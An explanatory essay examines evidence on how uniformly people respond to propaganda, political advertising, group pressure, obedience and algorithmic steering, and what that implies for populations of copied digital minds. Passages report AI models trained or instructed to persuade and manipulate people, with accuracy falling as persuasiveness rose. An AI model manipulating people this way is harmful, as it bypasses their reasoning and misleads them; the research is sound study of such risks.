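The economist Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) studied German radio by comparing places with better and worse reception. Before 1933, the broadcasts leaned against the Nazis and reduced the Nazi vote. Once Hitler was in power, radio increased it. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) reports that radio's effect on hatred of Jews depended on the audience. Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews and more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* where antisemitism had long been common, but fewer of both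 where it had been rare.

Nazi schools had longer to influence people. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After allowing for education and other differences, the gap was 5.8 percentage points.

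That is a remarkable effect to find more than 50 years after the regime fell. Still, about 90% of the people who had been children under the Nazis were not committed antisemites when surveyed. This does not show that 90% resisted the propaganda at the time, because the definition of a committed antisemite is strict, these people had spent most of their lives in a country that taught them the opposite, and some may have hidden their views from the interviewer.

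Like the radio broadcasts, the schooling had more effect where antisemitism was already stronger. Voigtländer and Voth compared areas by how they had voted between 1890 and 1912, when several parties campaigned mainly against Jews. They estimate that growing up under the Nazis added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed antisemites in places where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had averaged 10% of the vote.

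Part of such a gap can arise even if propaganda moves everyone by the same amount, so the gap is weaker evidence of uneven responses than it looks. The table assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve and that people count as extremists when they pass a certain point. It shows how the share of extremists changes when everyone moves the same distance towards that point, measured in standard deviations.

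| Extremists beforehand | After everyone moves 0.1 | After everyone moves 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 50% | 54% | 69% |

The same propaganda creates more extremists where there were more to begin with, because more people there were already close to becoming extremists. Counting extremists therefore exaggerates how differently people respond to propaganda.

Voigtländer and Voth's other measure avoids most of this problem because it averages the answers to all seven questions, so people's answers affect it even if they don't cross a threshold. The response still seems uneven on this measure. Growing up under the Nazis made people about 0.3 points more hostile in places with no history of antisemitic voting and about 0.5 points more hostile where antisemitic parties had averaged 10% of the vote.

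That still leaves open whether the children's minds differed or only their surroundings. A teacher in a town with a long antisemitic tradition may have taught the racial curriculum with more enthusiasm, and parents there were probably less likely to contradict it. If copies of one child had grown up in towns with different traditions, they might have ended up with different views too. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not help to explain how much its children were affected, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute most of the effect to schools and the Hitler Youth. Those reached nearly every child in the country, so it is hard to explain the uneven results by saying that some children missed the message.

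### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged its listeners to kill them. Many writers have treated the broadcasts as the clearest case of propaganda turning ordinary people into killers.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure the station's effect. Rwanda is hilly, and hills block radio signals, so whether a village could hear RTLM was partly a matter of luck. He estimated each village's reception from the terrain and transmitter locations, and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence. Participation was 12 to 13% higher for each standard deviation increase in reception. Reception of the other national station, which was much less extreme, made no detectable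 difference.

Adding up the effects across the country, he attributed about 10% of prosecutions to RTLM, or 51,000 of some 509,000. The villages in the study had roughly 5 million inhabitants, counting children and victims. On these figures, the station raised the share of inhabitants who took part in the genocide by about one percentage point, from 9% to 10%.

The station also influenced many people beyond its own listeners. Of the extra people who joined in militia violence, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 6,000 to broadcasts in their own village and 16,000 to broadcasts in neighbouring ones. His explanation is that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited other men.

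Straus's interviews support the same conclusion. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85% of those who answered said no. None of the 210 named radio as their main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually an official or a group of violent men. Those who did blame the radio tended to have been leaders and to have committed more violence, though they may have been the most extreme before they started listening. Convicts also have reasons to lie, but most did not blame the radio even though it would have been an easy excuse.

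Straus, who argues that RTLM's effect was real but marginal, is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott than writers often suggest. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that 10% of participation in the genocide would not have happened without the station, and Straus found that 15% of perpetrators said radio had led them to take part. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) adds that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's main point, that the broadcasts mattered only in a setting that was already violent.

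Danning is more sceptical. Half of the villages had reception in no more than about 10% of their area, but Rwandans often gathered to listen where the signal was good, so reception may be a poor guide to how many people heard the station. He also found that knowing a village's reception barely helps to predict how many of its people took part. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary published by FIRE, the free-speech organization he worked for, he therefore concludes that reception is unlikely to have caused violence.

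That conclusion is too strong. Villages differed in many ways, so a factor that caused a tenth of the violence might barely improve predictions of it. If reception is a poor measure of listening, the true effect of listening could also be larger than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. But Danning is right that the 10% figure is much less certain than it looks.

The station had to persuade few people, which is important for the question of monoculture. A message that fails on most of its audience can still do terrible harm if it works on people who can recruit or threaten the others. Some listeners may not have changed their beliefs at all. RTLM also told them that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, which mattered to people who already wanted to do so.

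### Political advertisements

Election experiments measure people's responses more exactly, though they test much milder messages. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some participants one or two current campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, then asked everyone about the candidates.

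On average, the advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about five people in 100 moving one step. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Coppock and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a small average effect hides large effects on particular groups. They found little sign of this. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in closely contested states and people elsewhere.

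These results are better evidence that the effects were small than that they were similar across groups. In one analysis, the average effect on opinions was 0.056 points, and Democrats moved 0.035 points more than Republicans. The margin of error on that difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.10, so the experiments can't show whether Democrats moved several times as far as Republicans or slightly less far. But they make it very unlikely that either party moved by as much as half a point.

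A later correction weakens the case for even effects a little further. The original article gave a p-value of 0.96 for one test of whether the effects on voting were the same across advertisements and groups, which would mean the results varied no more than chance predicts. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this to 0.0961, so variation that large would arise by chance only about one time in ten. The matching test for opinions of the candidates gave 0.0002, so those effects almost certainly varied, though perhaps more between advertisements than between people.

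Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed a far larger dataset: every test that 51 left-leaning American campaigns ran with one company in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Immediately after people watched, the average advertisement had changed their vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns.

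The advertisements' true effects varied, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in 2018. If the effects follow a bell curve, a campaign that made ten advertisements and could tell which was best would gain about 4.6 points from it, instead of the average 2.3. But nobody could reliably tell in advance which one was best. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether attacks, new facts, testimonials or appeals to anger made advertisements more persuasive, and what seemed to help in 2018 often did not help in 2020. If people everywhere shared one well-known weak spot, professional persuaders with large budgets would probably have learned by now how to use it to win votes.

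### Whether opposed groups move together

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues more broadly that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. He concludes from a series of randomized experiments that unwelcome arguments rarely or never backfire by driving opponents further away, although many psychologists had believed that they can. The idea goes back to his dissertation, in which Coppock (2016) ran 20 survey experiments and found small changes of opinion that mostly lasted at least ten days and did not depend on people's background or politics.

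If this is right, it is the best evidence so far for the monoculture argument. Supporters and opponents of a policy differ about as much as people do on anything, yet reading the same paragraph shifts their views in the same direction.

However, the experiments cannot show that everyone responds alike. Most participants see only one version of the material, so researchers cannot tell how far any individual's views moved. Coppock's results rule out a large difference between the groups he compared, but people within a group may still differ a lot.

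The historical cases also seem to contradict him. Nazi radio apparently reduced antisemitic acts in places without an antisemitic tradition. Danning also mentions a study in which Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties.

Both findings may be compatible with Coppock's if information can support a different conclusion from the one the broadcaster intended. Croats who listened to hostile broadcasts from Serbia learnt that people in Serbia were hostile to them, and a nationalist vote is an understandable response to that. A survey experiment usually gives people an argument about a policy, from which they learn less about the speaker. With real propaganda, listeners also learn something about who is behind it, and those on opposite sides can draw opposite conclusions from that even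 if they reason in the same way.

### How much targeting adds

Another way to test how alike people are is to see whether targeting, or showing different messages to different people, makes a campaign more effective. If everyone responded alike, the same message would work best for everyone and targeting would not help. The more people differ, the more it should help.

Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested this with messages about two policies. Targeting helped much more for one policy than for the other, and the benefit was even smaller in a second experiment. According to MIT News, choosing messages based on a single characteristic of the audience worked as well as using several. People's responses therefore varied enough for targeting to help, but more detailed profiles did not increase the benefit.

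Language models can write a new message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that gave GPT-4 people's answers about their background and politics and had it write messages to persuade them on four political issues. In the experiment, which had 8,587 participants, the messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not measurably more persuasive than the generic ones.

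In 2025 Hackenburg and other colleagues published a much larger study in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people took part and 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and telling them how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

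We would expect all of this if people respond to arguments in much the same way. But it could also be that age, sex and party are the wrong things to target. Stango and Zinman found that even cognitive skill is a poor guide to which biases a person has, so a campaign that knows someone's age and party may know almost nothing about which exploits would work on them. Targeting would then have weak results because the campaign doesn't know how people differ, even if they do.

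If so, some of humanity's protection is temporary. Differences between people protect them less well against a propagandist who can tailor a message to each person than against one who sends everyone the same message. A model that talks to someone for an hour can tailor its arguments without a profile of that person, since it can try one argument after another and see how the person responds. A propagandist targeting a population of copies would not need to do this for each copy, because whatever worked on one would probably work on most of the others.

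### Opposed beliefs and rival propagandists

Even if Coppock is right about individuals as well as groups, and every message moves everyone by the same small amount, that would not show that humanity is a monoculture. People who respond alike can still be hard to mislead all at once if they start with different beliefs.

In a hypothetical referendum, people vote yes if their support for a proposal is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Support follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If an advertisement adds two points to everyone's support, only about 4% of people change their vote, because the rest were already above 50 or more than two points below it.

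If the voters were all copies of one person whose support is 49, the same advertisement would change nearly every vote. If that person's support were 30, it would change almost none. The copies respond to the advertisement exactly as the human voters do, and only their starting support is different.

A copied population could therefore be harder to persuade than humanity for a long time and then be persuaded all at once. Several things would slow this down. The effects of advertising fade quickly, so small pushes do not simply add up, and copies would drift apart as they lived separate lives. It would also be fairly easy to give copies opposed beliefs on purpose, by having them read different newspapers for a few years. Giving them different biases would be harder. But opposed beliefs would not protect against an exploit that works regardless of what someone believes. For example, a misleading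 anchor shifts people's estimates of Chicago's population when they have no idea what it is.

Rival propagandists are the other main protection. If one party's advertisement adds two points to everyone's support for it and its opponent's takes two points away, nobody's support changes overall. It helps here that people respond alike, because if some responded only to the first party and others only to the second, the two campaigns would drive them apart. Campaigns in American elections may achieve so little partly because someone is always paying for the opposite message. However, this cannot explain the small effects in experiments where people watched only one advertisement.

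Radio had cost the Nazis votes, but it began to win them votes within weeks of Hitler's appointment, once they controlled the transmitters. It is hard to believe that German minds had changed in the meantime. Much of people's protection from propaganda depends on who is allowed to speak, and a population of copied minds could have that protection too.

Rival messages do not always help, though. Straus notes that Rwandans could also pick up the BBC and a station run by the Tutsi-led rebels. But a Hutu farmer had little reason to believe the station of an army invading his country. A rival message protects only people willing to trust it, and in a war that may be almost nobody on the other side.

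Competition also works only on questions where somebody gains by disagreeing. Parties attack each other's claims about taxes because they want different taxes, but they have no such reason to attack a mistake they share, such as a belief in bloodletting. The more alike the rivals are, the more mistakes they will share.

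## Psychological exploits and how many people they work on

People can usually ignore propaganda. Psychologists have studied influences that are harder to ignore, such as a room full of people who all give the same wrong answer, or an authority who orders someone to hurt a stranger. If the monoculture argument is right that one exploit could work on nearly everyone, some of these influences should come close to working on nearly everyone, and their effects should be larger than a shifted guess about the height of Everest.

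### What counts as an exploit

An input that changes someone's mind is an exploit only if it leads them against their own interests or standards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people evidence and lets them weigh it, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, for example by taking advantage of a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

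A manipulation that works on nearly everyone is evidence of a cognitive monoculture only if a better reasoner with the same information would have resisted it. A false shout of "Fire!" empties almost any building, but this reveals little about how the people inside think, because leaving is sensible for anyone who can't check whether there is a fire.

How often an exploit keeps working on the same person matters too, along with its reach and strength. The Müller-Lyer illusion works on nearly everyone every time they look, but it is weak, because people trust a ruler over their eyes. A confidence trick may cost someone their savings but probably won't work on them twice.

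How many people an exploit works on also depends on how large an effect counts as working. Suppose an exploit moves people by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, 87% of people move by at least one point, but only 11% move by at least 20.

The choice between counting beliefs and counting actions matters too. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, most of whom talked to an AI model that was trying to influence them. On public policy and health, the Indian participants' existing beliefs grew stronger less often than other people's, yet they more often agreed to do something, such as sign a petition or give up part of their payment. (The comparison between countries includes people who only read information cards, so it may reflect how readily people agree to requests rather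 than how easily an AI model manipulates them.)

### Group pressure

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was usually obvious. But the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some tasks they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant spoke. The 123 real participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those tasks.

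Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 202 people, each of whom sat with five actors. When the actors gave wrong answers, unpaid participants did too 33% of the time, compared with 25% for participants who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Among the unpaid participants, between 10% and 47% went along with the actors, depending on the lines they were judging.

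The same actors then answered questions about politics. When they all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors all said no. So at least 43% of people would have given a different answer in front of a different group, a far larger effect than political advertisements have. But these people may not have held strong views about trade unions, and they may not have believed what they said in front of five strangers.

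Group pressure seems to work everywhere, though not equally well. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) reviewed 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries and found that conformity had fallen in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on their group. *Two Key Studies of Cultural Dimensions*, a study guide from Save My Exams, lists some of the review's effect sizes, which range from 0.56 in France to 2.48 in Fiji, with the United States at 0.90. Most of the close replications used male American students, so the figures for other countries probably rest on few studies.

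It is hard to predict who will resist group pressure. Franzen and Mader tested their participants' intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly related to conformity in the whole sample, with more open people conforming less, and they say even that result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. An employer looking for people to copy who can resist group pressure would have to test them under it.

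### Repeated attempts

An error rate of a third could mean that a third of people always give in, or that everyone gives in a third of the time. After six attempts, 67% of people would still never have given in if the first is true, but only about 9% if the second is.

A Bosnian replication suggests that the truth lies between the two. Its error rate was 35%, according to Franzen and Mader, and *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that 59% of the participants conformed at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to conform, 92% would have done so at least once within six tasks. Many people therefore seem to resist this kind of pressure consistently, at least during one session.

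Whether the same people resist every time matters most when attempts are easy to repeat, as with fraudulent emails. Suppose each email fools 5% of a company's staff. If every employee has the same 5% chance of falling for each one, ten emails will fool 40% of them at least once, and fifty will fool 92%. If instead one employee in ten falls for half of the emails and the rest never fall for any, the total never rises above 10%. A single test email would fool 5% of staff in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

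Learning complicates this, because someone who has just lost money to a fraud may be more careful next time, and so may colleagues who hear about it. But the swindler can change the email, and someone who sees through fake invoices may still believe a message that seems to come from their boss.

### Obedience to authority

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, begun in the early 1960s, are the closest thing in psychology to a strong exploit that works on many people. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Many participants were visibly distressed but continued to the highest voltage because the experimenter told them to.

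Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* gives average obedience rates of 60.94% in American studies and 65.94% in studies elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual countries varied more. A Maricopa Community Colleges textbook, citing the psychologist Thomas Blass, gives 42% for India, about 50% for Spain and about 80% for Germany and Austria. Researchers did not all follow the same procedure, so these gaps may not reflect national differences.

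There are good reasons not to treat 60-odd per cent as a fact about human nature. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, each with a small sample, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's *Meta-Milgram* calls the variation in obedience between them striking. Critics have also long doubted that all the participants believed the shocks were real. Anyone who saw through the deception and played along was not violating their own standards, so they should not count as a victim of an exploit.

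Better experiments could settle some of this, but the ethical rules that American psychologists and Congress adopted in 1973 and 1974 effectively ended full replications in the United States. Researchers have since had to run partial or modified versions, which found that people behave much as they did in the 1960s.

*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) describes how this work shaped two generations of social scientists' explanations of why hundreds of thousands of Germans took part in the Holocaust. Whether 40% or 65% of people obey makes little difference to those explanations, since either would supply more than enough perpetrators, but it matters a great deal to whether humanity is a monoculture. Even if we take the results at face value, more than a third of people refused, although an experienced authority in a laboratory was giving his full attention to getting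 them to obey, and it would be difficult to put a whole country under the same pressure.

### The broadcast of 1997

Some science fiction stories feature a picture or sound that disables anyone who perceives it. The closest real case is a Pokémon cartoon episode that aired in Japan in 1997. A few seconds of flashing red and blue light caused seizures in 685 children, according to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*.

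The effect on those children was very strong, since no amount of clear thinking would have helped them. But almost all of the millions of people who watched the programme were unharmed. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites an estimate that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Estimates of the share of people whose brains respond abnormally to flashing light range from 0.3% to 8%, and most of these people never have a seizure because of it.

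*Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the people who went to hospital had never had a seizure before, so most of them probably didn't know they were vulnerable. If someone had copied one of them for an unrelated talent, a billion copies might have had the same hidden weakness, provided the copying process reproduced it. Like the fault in the corn of 1970, the weakness could have gone unnoticed until something triggered it.

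Seizures in a few hundred children led regulators in Japan and Britain to write rules about flashing images, which protected other viewers too. The rules later spread to other countries, and seizures linked to television became less common in Japan, according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*.

### A program that learned to steer people

People discovered all these effects by accident or ingenuity. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to find exploits automatically. They trained a neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict what someone would do next. Using this network as a stand-in for a human, they then trained a second program to find inputs that pushed the network's choices in the desired direction. Finally, they tried the second program on new people recruited online.

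| Task | People used to train the stand-in | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, 100 times, to win small rewards | 484 | 157 | People chose the program's target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference |
| Press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one, 350 times | 770 | 139 | People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order |
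| Invest money over ten rounds with a partner who decides how much to pay back | 232 | 209 | As the partner, the program earned significantly more than one that repaid at random |

In the first task, the program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. But people learned about a reward only if they chose the square that had it. The program tended to put rewards on the target square when people were about to choose it, and on the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one.

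In the investment task, the program repaid generously at first, then less and less once people trusted it. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version that aimed for equal earnings. In a test with another 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings, so the same method can be used to steer people towards fairness.

The program's strategy carried over well from one group to another. It got the human stand-in to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and real people 70%. But it carried over badly to a different kind of learner. In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, the program trained on human choices got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time. A program trained to steer that algorithm managed 58% against the human stand-in. Each program had reached more than 73% against the learner it was trained on.

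This is evidence for the monoculture argument. A strategy learned from 484 people worked on 157 strangers, so the two groups must have been similar in ways the algorithm was not. But in this task and the investment game, the program adapted to what each person did, so it had not found one input that works on everybody. In the shape task, it had no access to people's responses, and it caused only about two extra mistakes in 350 trials, though that task may leave less room for influence.

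The stakes were also tiny. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), a later study of the same choice task, shows roughly what being steered cost people. It describes an algorithm that won an international competition to bias people's choices. The algorithm relied on a hunch that people like regular patterns, so it placed rewards on the target square at predictable intervals for as long as people kept choosing it. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time. Those who chose the two squares about equally often earned 28 cents on average, and the others earned 24.6 cents.

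The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report implies that how often people in the competition chose the target varied with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight chose the target no more than half the time. If everyone had a fixed 70% chance of choosing the target, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Some of the remaining variation may still be luck, since a person who happened to find an early reward on the other square might have kept choosing it. Even so, the best algorithm in the competition seems to have failed on a fair number of people.

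### Whether exploits that reach everyone have to be weak

Illusions and anchors affect almost everyone but do little harm, whereas the flashing lights seriously harmed very few people. These examples may suggest, but don't prove, that no exploit can be both widespread and powerful, and that a powerful one has to be tailored to its victim. That would be reassuring for humanity, since tailoring takes effort.

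Part of this pattern is true by definition. Any exploit will move more people at least a little than it will move a lot, so a researcher who counts small effects will find a wider reach. Limits on what researchers are allowed to do may also explain part of it. They can give thousands of people a misleading anchor, but no ethics committee would let them test whether a message could make thousands empty their bank accounts. Milgram's experiments, which came closest to combining reach and strength, are among those researchers can no longer repeat in full.

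Attempts to influence many people with little effort tend to have small effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. The estimated average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, close to nothing, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. But that average covers many kinds of nudge, and a few could work well.

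The evidence that strong exploits need tailoring is weaker. In the competition, the pattern-based algorithm responded to each person's choices, but it beat the best fixed sequence of rewards by only about five percentage points. That sequence, which was the same for everyone, therefore achieved about 65%, or three quarters of the effect. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether tailored messages persuade better, a question that also matters for political campaigns.

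Psychological tricks also seem to add little to an AI model's influence. In the experiments on public policy by Akbulut and colleagues, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies that contained one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not measurably change how many people it influenced. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, perhaps because people noticed them or because the model used them on people who were already resisting. In a trial with 233 people, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found that an AI model with a simple hidden aim swayed decisions about as effectively as one that also had a set of established psychological strategies.

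So the trade-off between reach and strength looks more like a pattern in the exploits people have found so far than a law. No known exploit works on nearly everyone and also has a strong effect, unless one counts lies that would fool any reasonable mind. There is good evidence that one exploit could cause small errors in nearly everyone, but not that one could cause the large errors that would make a monoculture dangerous.

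### Exploits that nobody has been able to look for

A defender of the monoculture argument can reply that nobody has searched properly. According to *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which announced the competition, even the choice task allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the 50 rewards over 100 choices. A person can try only a handful before getting tired or bored, and remembers the earlier ones. Spoken sentences and moving pictures allow far more possibilities.

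Researchers can search for exploits more thoroughly in computer vision than in people. They can test an object-recognition program as often as they like, and they have found tiny changes to pictures that make the program identify a completely different object. Few people would have guessed beforehand that such changes existed. Human vision might have similar faults that nobody has found, because nobody can show a person a million pictures and adjust each one based on their response to the last.

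*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed to fool machines also sway people's judgements, though far less. Changes designed to fool people might affect them more, since strategies in the choice task also worked poorly on learners they weren't made for and much better on the kind they were.

Such a search would need a very accurate model of a person. In simulations for the 2019 competition, a sequence of rewards designed with the right model of the chooser produced a bias of 64%, but one designed with the wrong model produced only 53%. Searching harder can make this problem worse. The inputs that look most powerful are often strange ones that the model has no human data on, so the search may find flaws in the model that people don't have. Dezfouli and colleagues warn about this problem, which may help explain why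 their program did better against the stand-in than against real people.

Models of people are improving. Centaur, a language model trained further on data from psychology experiments, predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialized models did, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). But predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. When *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) let Centaur make its own choices in a task where the better option kept changing, some of its runs looked more like random switching than a response to rewards. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses networks trained on human data to estimate how people would respond in situations that rarely or never occurred in the data. An attacker would need such estimates to be right, and that is hard to check without testing people.

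Besides political campaigners, advertisers, preachers, generals and swindlers have spent thousands of years trying to influence people, apparently without finding a weakness that everyone shares. Their failure is the best reason to doubt that a powerful universal exploit exists, but it is weaker evidence about inputs that no human would think of trying, such as a precisely timed sequence of thousands of small rewards.

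Humans may therefore share a serious weakness that nobody has found. If so, their protection comes from being hard to experiment on rather than from their variety. Each attempt changes the person, takes time and may alert other people. Digital minds could lack that protection even if they were as varied as humans, because an attacker with a private copy of one could practise on it and reset it after every failure.

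## Averaging the errors of many people and of many copies

Differences between people are useful even when nobody is trying to exploit them, because people's mistakes partly cancel when they pool their judgements. In the best-known example, retold by Van Dolder and van den Assem, the scientist Francis Galton collected 800 tickets from a 1906 competition at an English livestock show, where visitors had guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. If one visitor had filled in all the tickets, the average would have been only about as accurate as that visitor's judgement.

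A crowd of copies would be in much the same position. Nobody has copied a person yet, so the nearest real case is one person who answers the same question several times.

### A million guesses at a casino

In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino displayed a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass inside the entrance of each casino. Visitors guessed how many objects it held. It held 12,564 pearls the first year, 23,363 pearls and diamonds the second, and 22,186 casino chips the third. The closest guess won €100,000. The company gave van Dolder and van den Assem every entry, nearly 1.2 million guesses in all. About 160,000 people took part each year, and about 60,000 of them guessed more than once.

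A few very high guesses pushed the ordinary average to between 4 and 10 times the true number. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, so that guessing double the true number and guessing half of it count as equal errors. By this measure the crowd was more accurate than 90% of the individual guesses in 2013, 84% in 2014 and about 50% in 2015.

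Averaging one person's guesses helped much less. In 2013 the mean squared error on the logarithmic scale was 3.12 for people's first guesses, 2.73 for their second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Part of that gain came from learning, since the second guesses were better than the first. To remove this effect, van Dolder and van den Assem also averaged each person's guesses in random order, with these results:

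| Guesses averaged from one person | Equally accurate number of different people, guessing once each |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 to 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.43 to 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.46 to 1.57 |

The benefit runs out quickly because asking the same person again removes only the noise, which had about half the variance of personal bias.

Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a similar result from a survey of nearly 7,000 blog readers, based on one question that asked them to estimate a distance to Moscow (2,486 km). The typical first guess was off by 918 km. Averaging it with the same person's second guess reduced the error to 916 km at best, while averaging it with a stranger's guess reduced it to 714 km. Crowds of 100 were typically off by 243 km.

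The post fits a curve to these results and extrapolates, not very seriously, to a future civilization of 10⁴⁶ simulated humans, who would get within 12 km. The post acknowledges that the curve assumes the error shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. But all the respondents together did worse than the typical crowd of 100. The post attributes this to chance, though a shared bias is a better explanation. An average of nearly 7,000 guesses has very little noise left in it, so the remaining error is mostly one the readers shared, and adding simulated humans who think like them would not reduce it.

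### How quickly copies would drift apart

A person's two guesses were less alike when more time separated them. When people entered both guesses at the same moment, the correlation between them was more than 0.8, so those who guessed higher than others the first time usually did so again. The correlation was about 0.5 when the guesses were several weeks apart.

Dividing 1 by this correlation gives the number of people whose guesses, one from each, would average out as accurately as unlimited guesses from one person. With more time between guesses, that number rises from about 1.25 to about 2. Van Dolder and van den Assem fitted a fuller model and estimated that it levels off between 1.75 and 1.99. Spacing out the guesses therefore helps, but lasting differences between people accounted for half or slightly more of the variation in their guesses.

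The temporary part of the resemblance halved about every eight days. Between two copies that changed independently, it would halve every four days. That is slow compared with the lives of spurs, the day-long copies in Hanson's scenario. If two spurs' guesses began with a correlation of 0.8, they would still be correlated at about 0.78 after a 12-hour working day, and many spur tasks take only an hour.

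The effect of time between guesses is less certain than the other casino results. People chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Van Dolder and van den Assem also mention a laboratory replication that found no benefit from waiting.

Repeated guesses by one person are an imperfect substitute for guesses by copies, because a person remembers the earlier guess. One person's guesses could vary more than those of copies, since someone who wants the €100,000 has a good reason to enter a different number the second time. They could also vary less, since someone who still believes the first number may stay close to it. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* found that averaging one's own guesses does not always help, and that the benefit depends on how people come up with the second one. Casino visitors could also talk to friends between guesses, which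 would bring in other people's judgement.

Copies of a digital mind could give answers even more alike than one person's repeated guesses. If two copies start in the same state, receive the same input and run without any source of randomness, they will give exactly the same answer, so averaging a million of them would be no more accurate than using one. The operator could vary the answers by adding randomness or showing each copy the container from a different angle, but averaging would then help only as much as it does for one person's repeated guesses.

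The casino contests probably understate personal bias, too. Van Dolder and van den Assem point out that everyone saw the same container, so people differed only in eyesight, skill at geometry and understanding of the task. On a question such as whether a bank will fail, people also know different things, and all the copies of one person would start out ignorant of the same facts. But copies might spend 20 years in different jobs and learn different things. We can't tell from a seven-week contest how much that would help.

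### How many originals would be enough

Suppose someone picks k people at random and makes the same very large number of copies of each. Averaging all their judgements removes the noise but not the shared bias, μ. It divides the variance of personal bias, τ², by k, because each original contributes one personal bias however many copies there are. The expected squared error is therefore

k originals, very many copies of each: μ² + τ² / k

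As k grows, this approaches μ², the error of the full human crowd.

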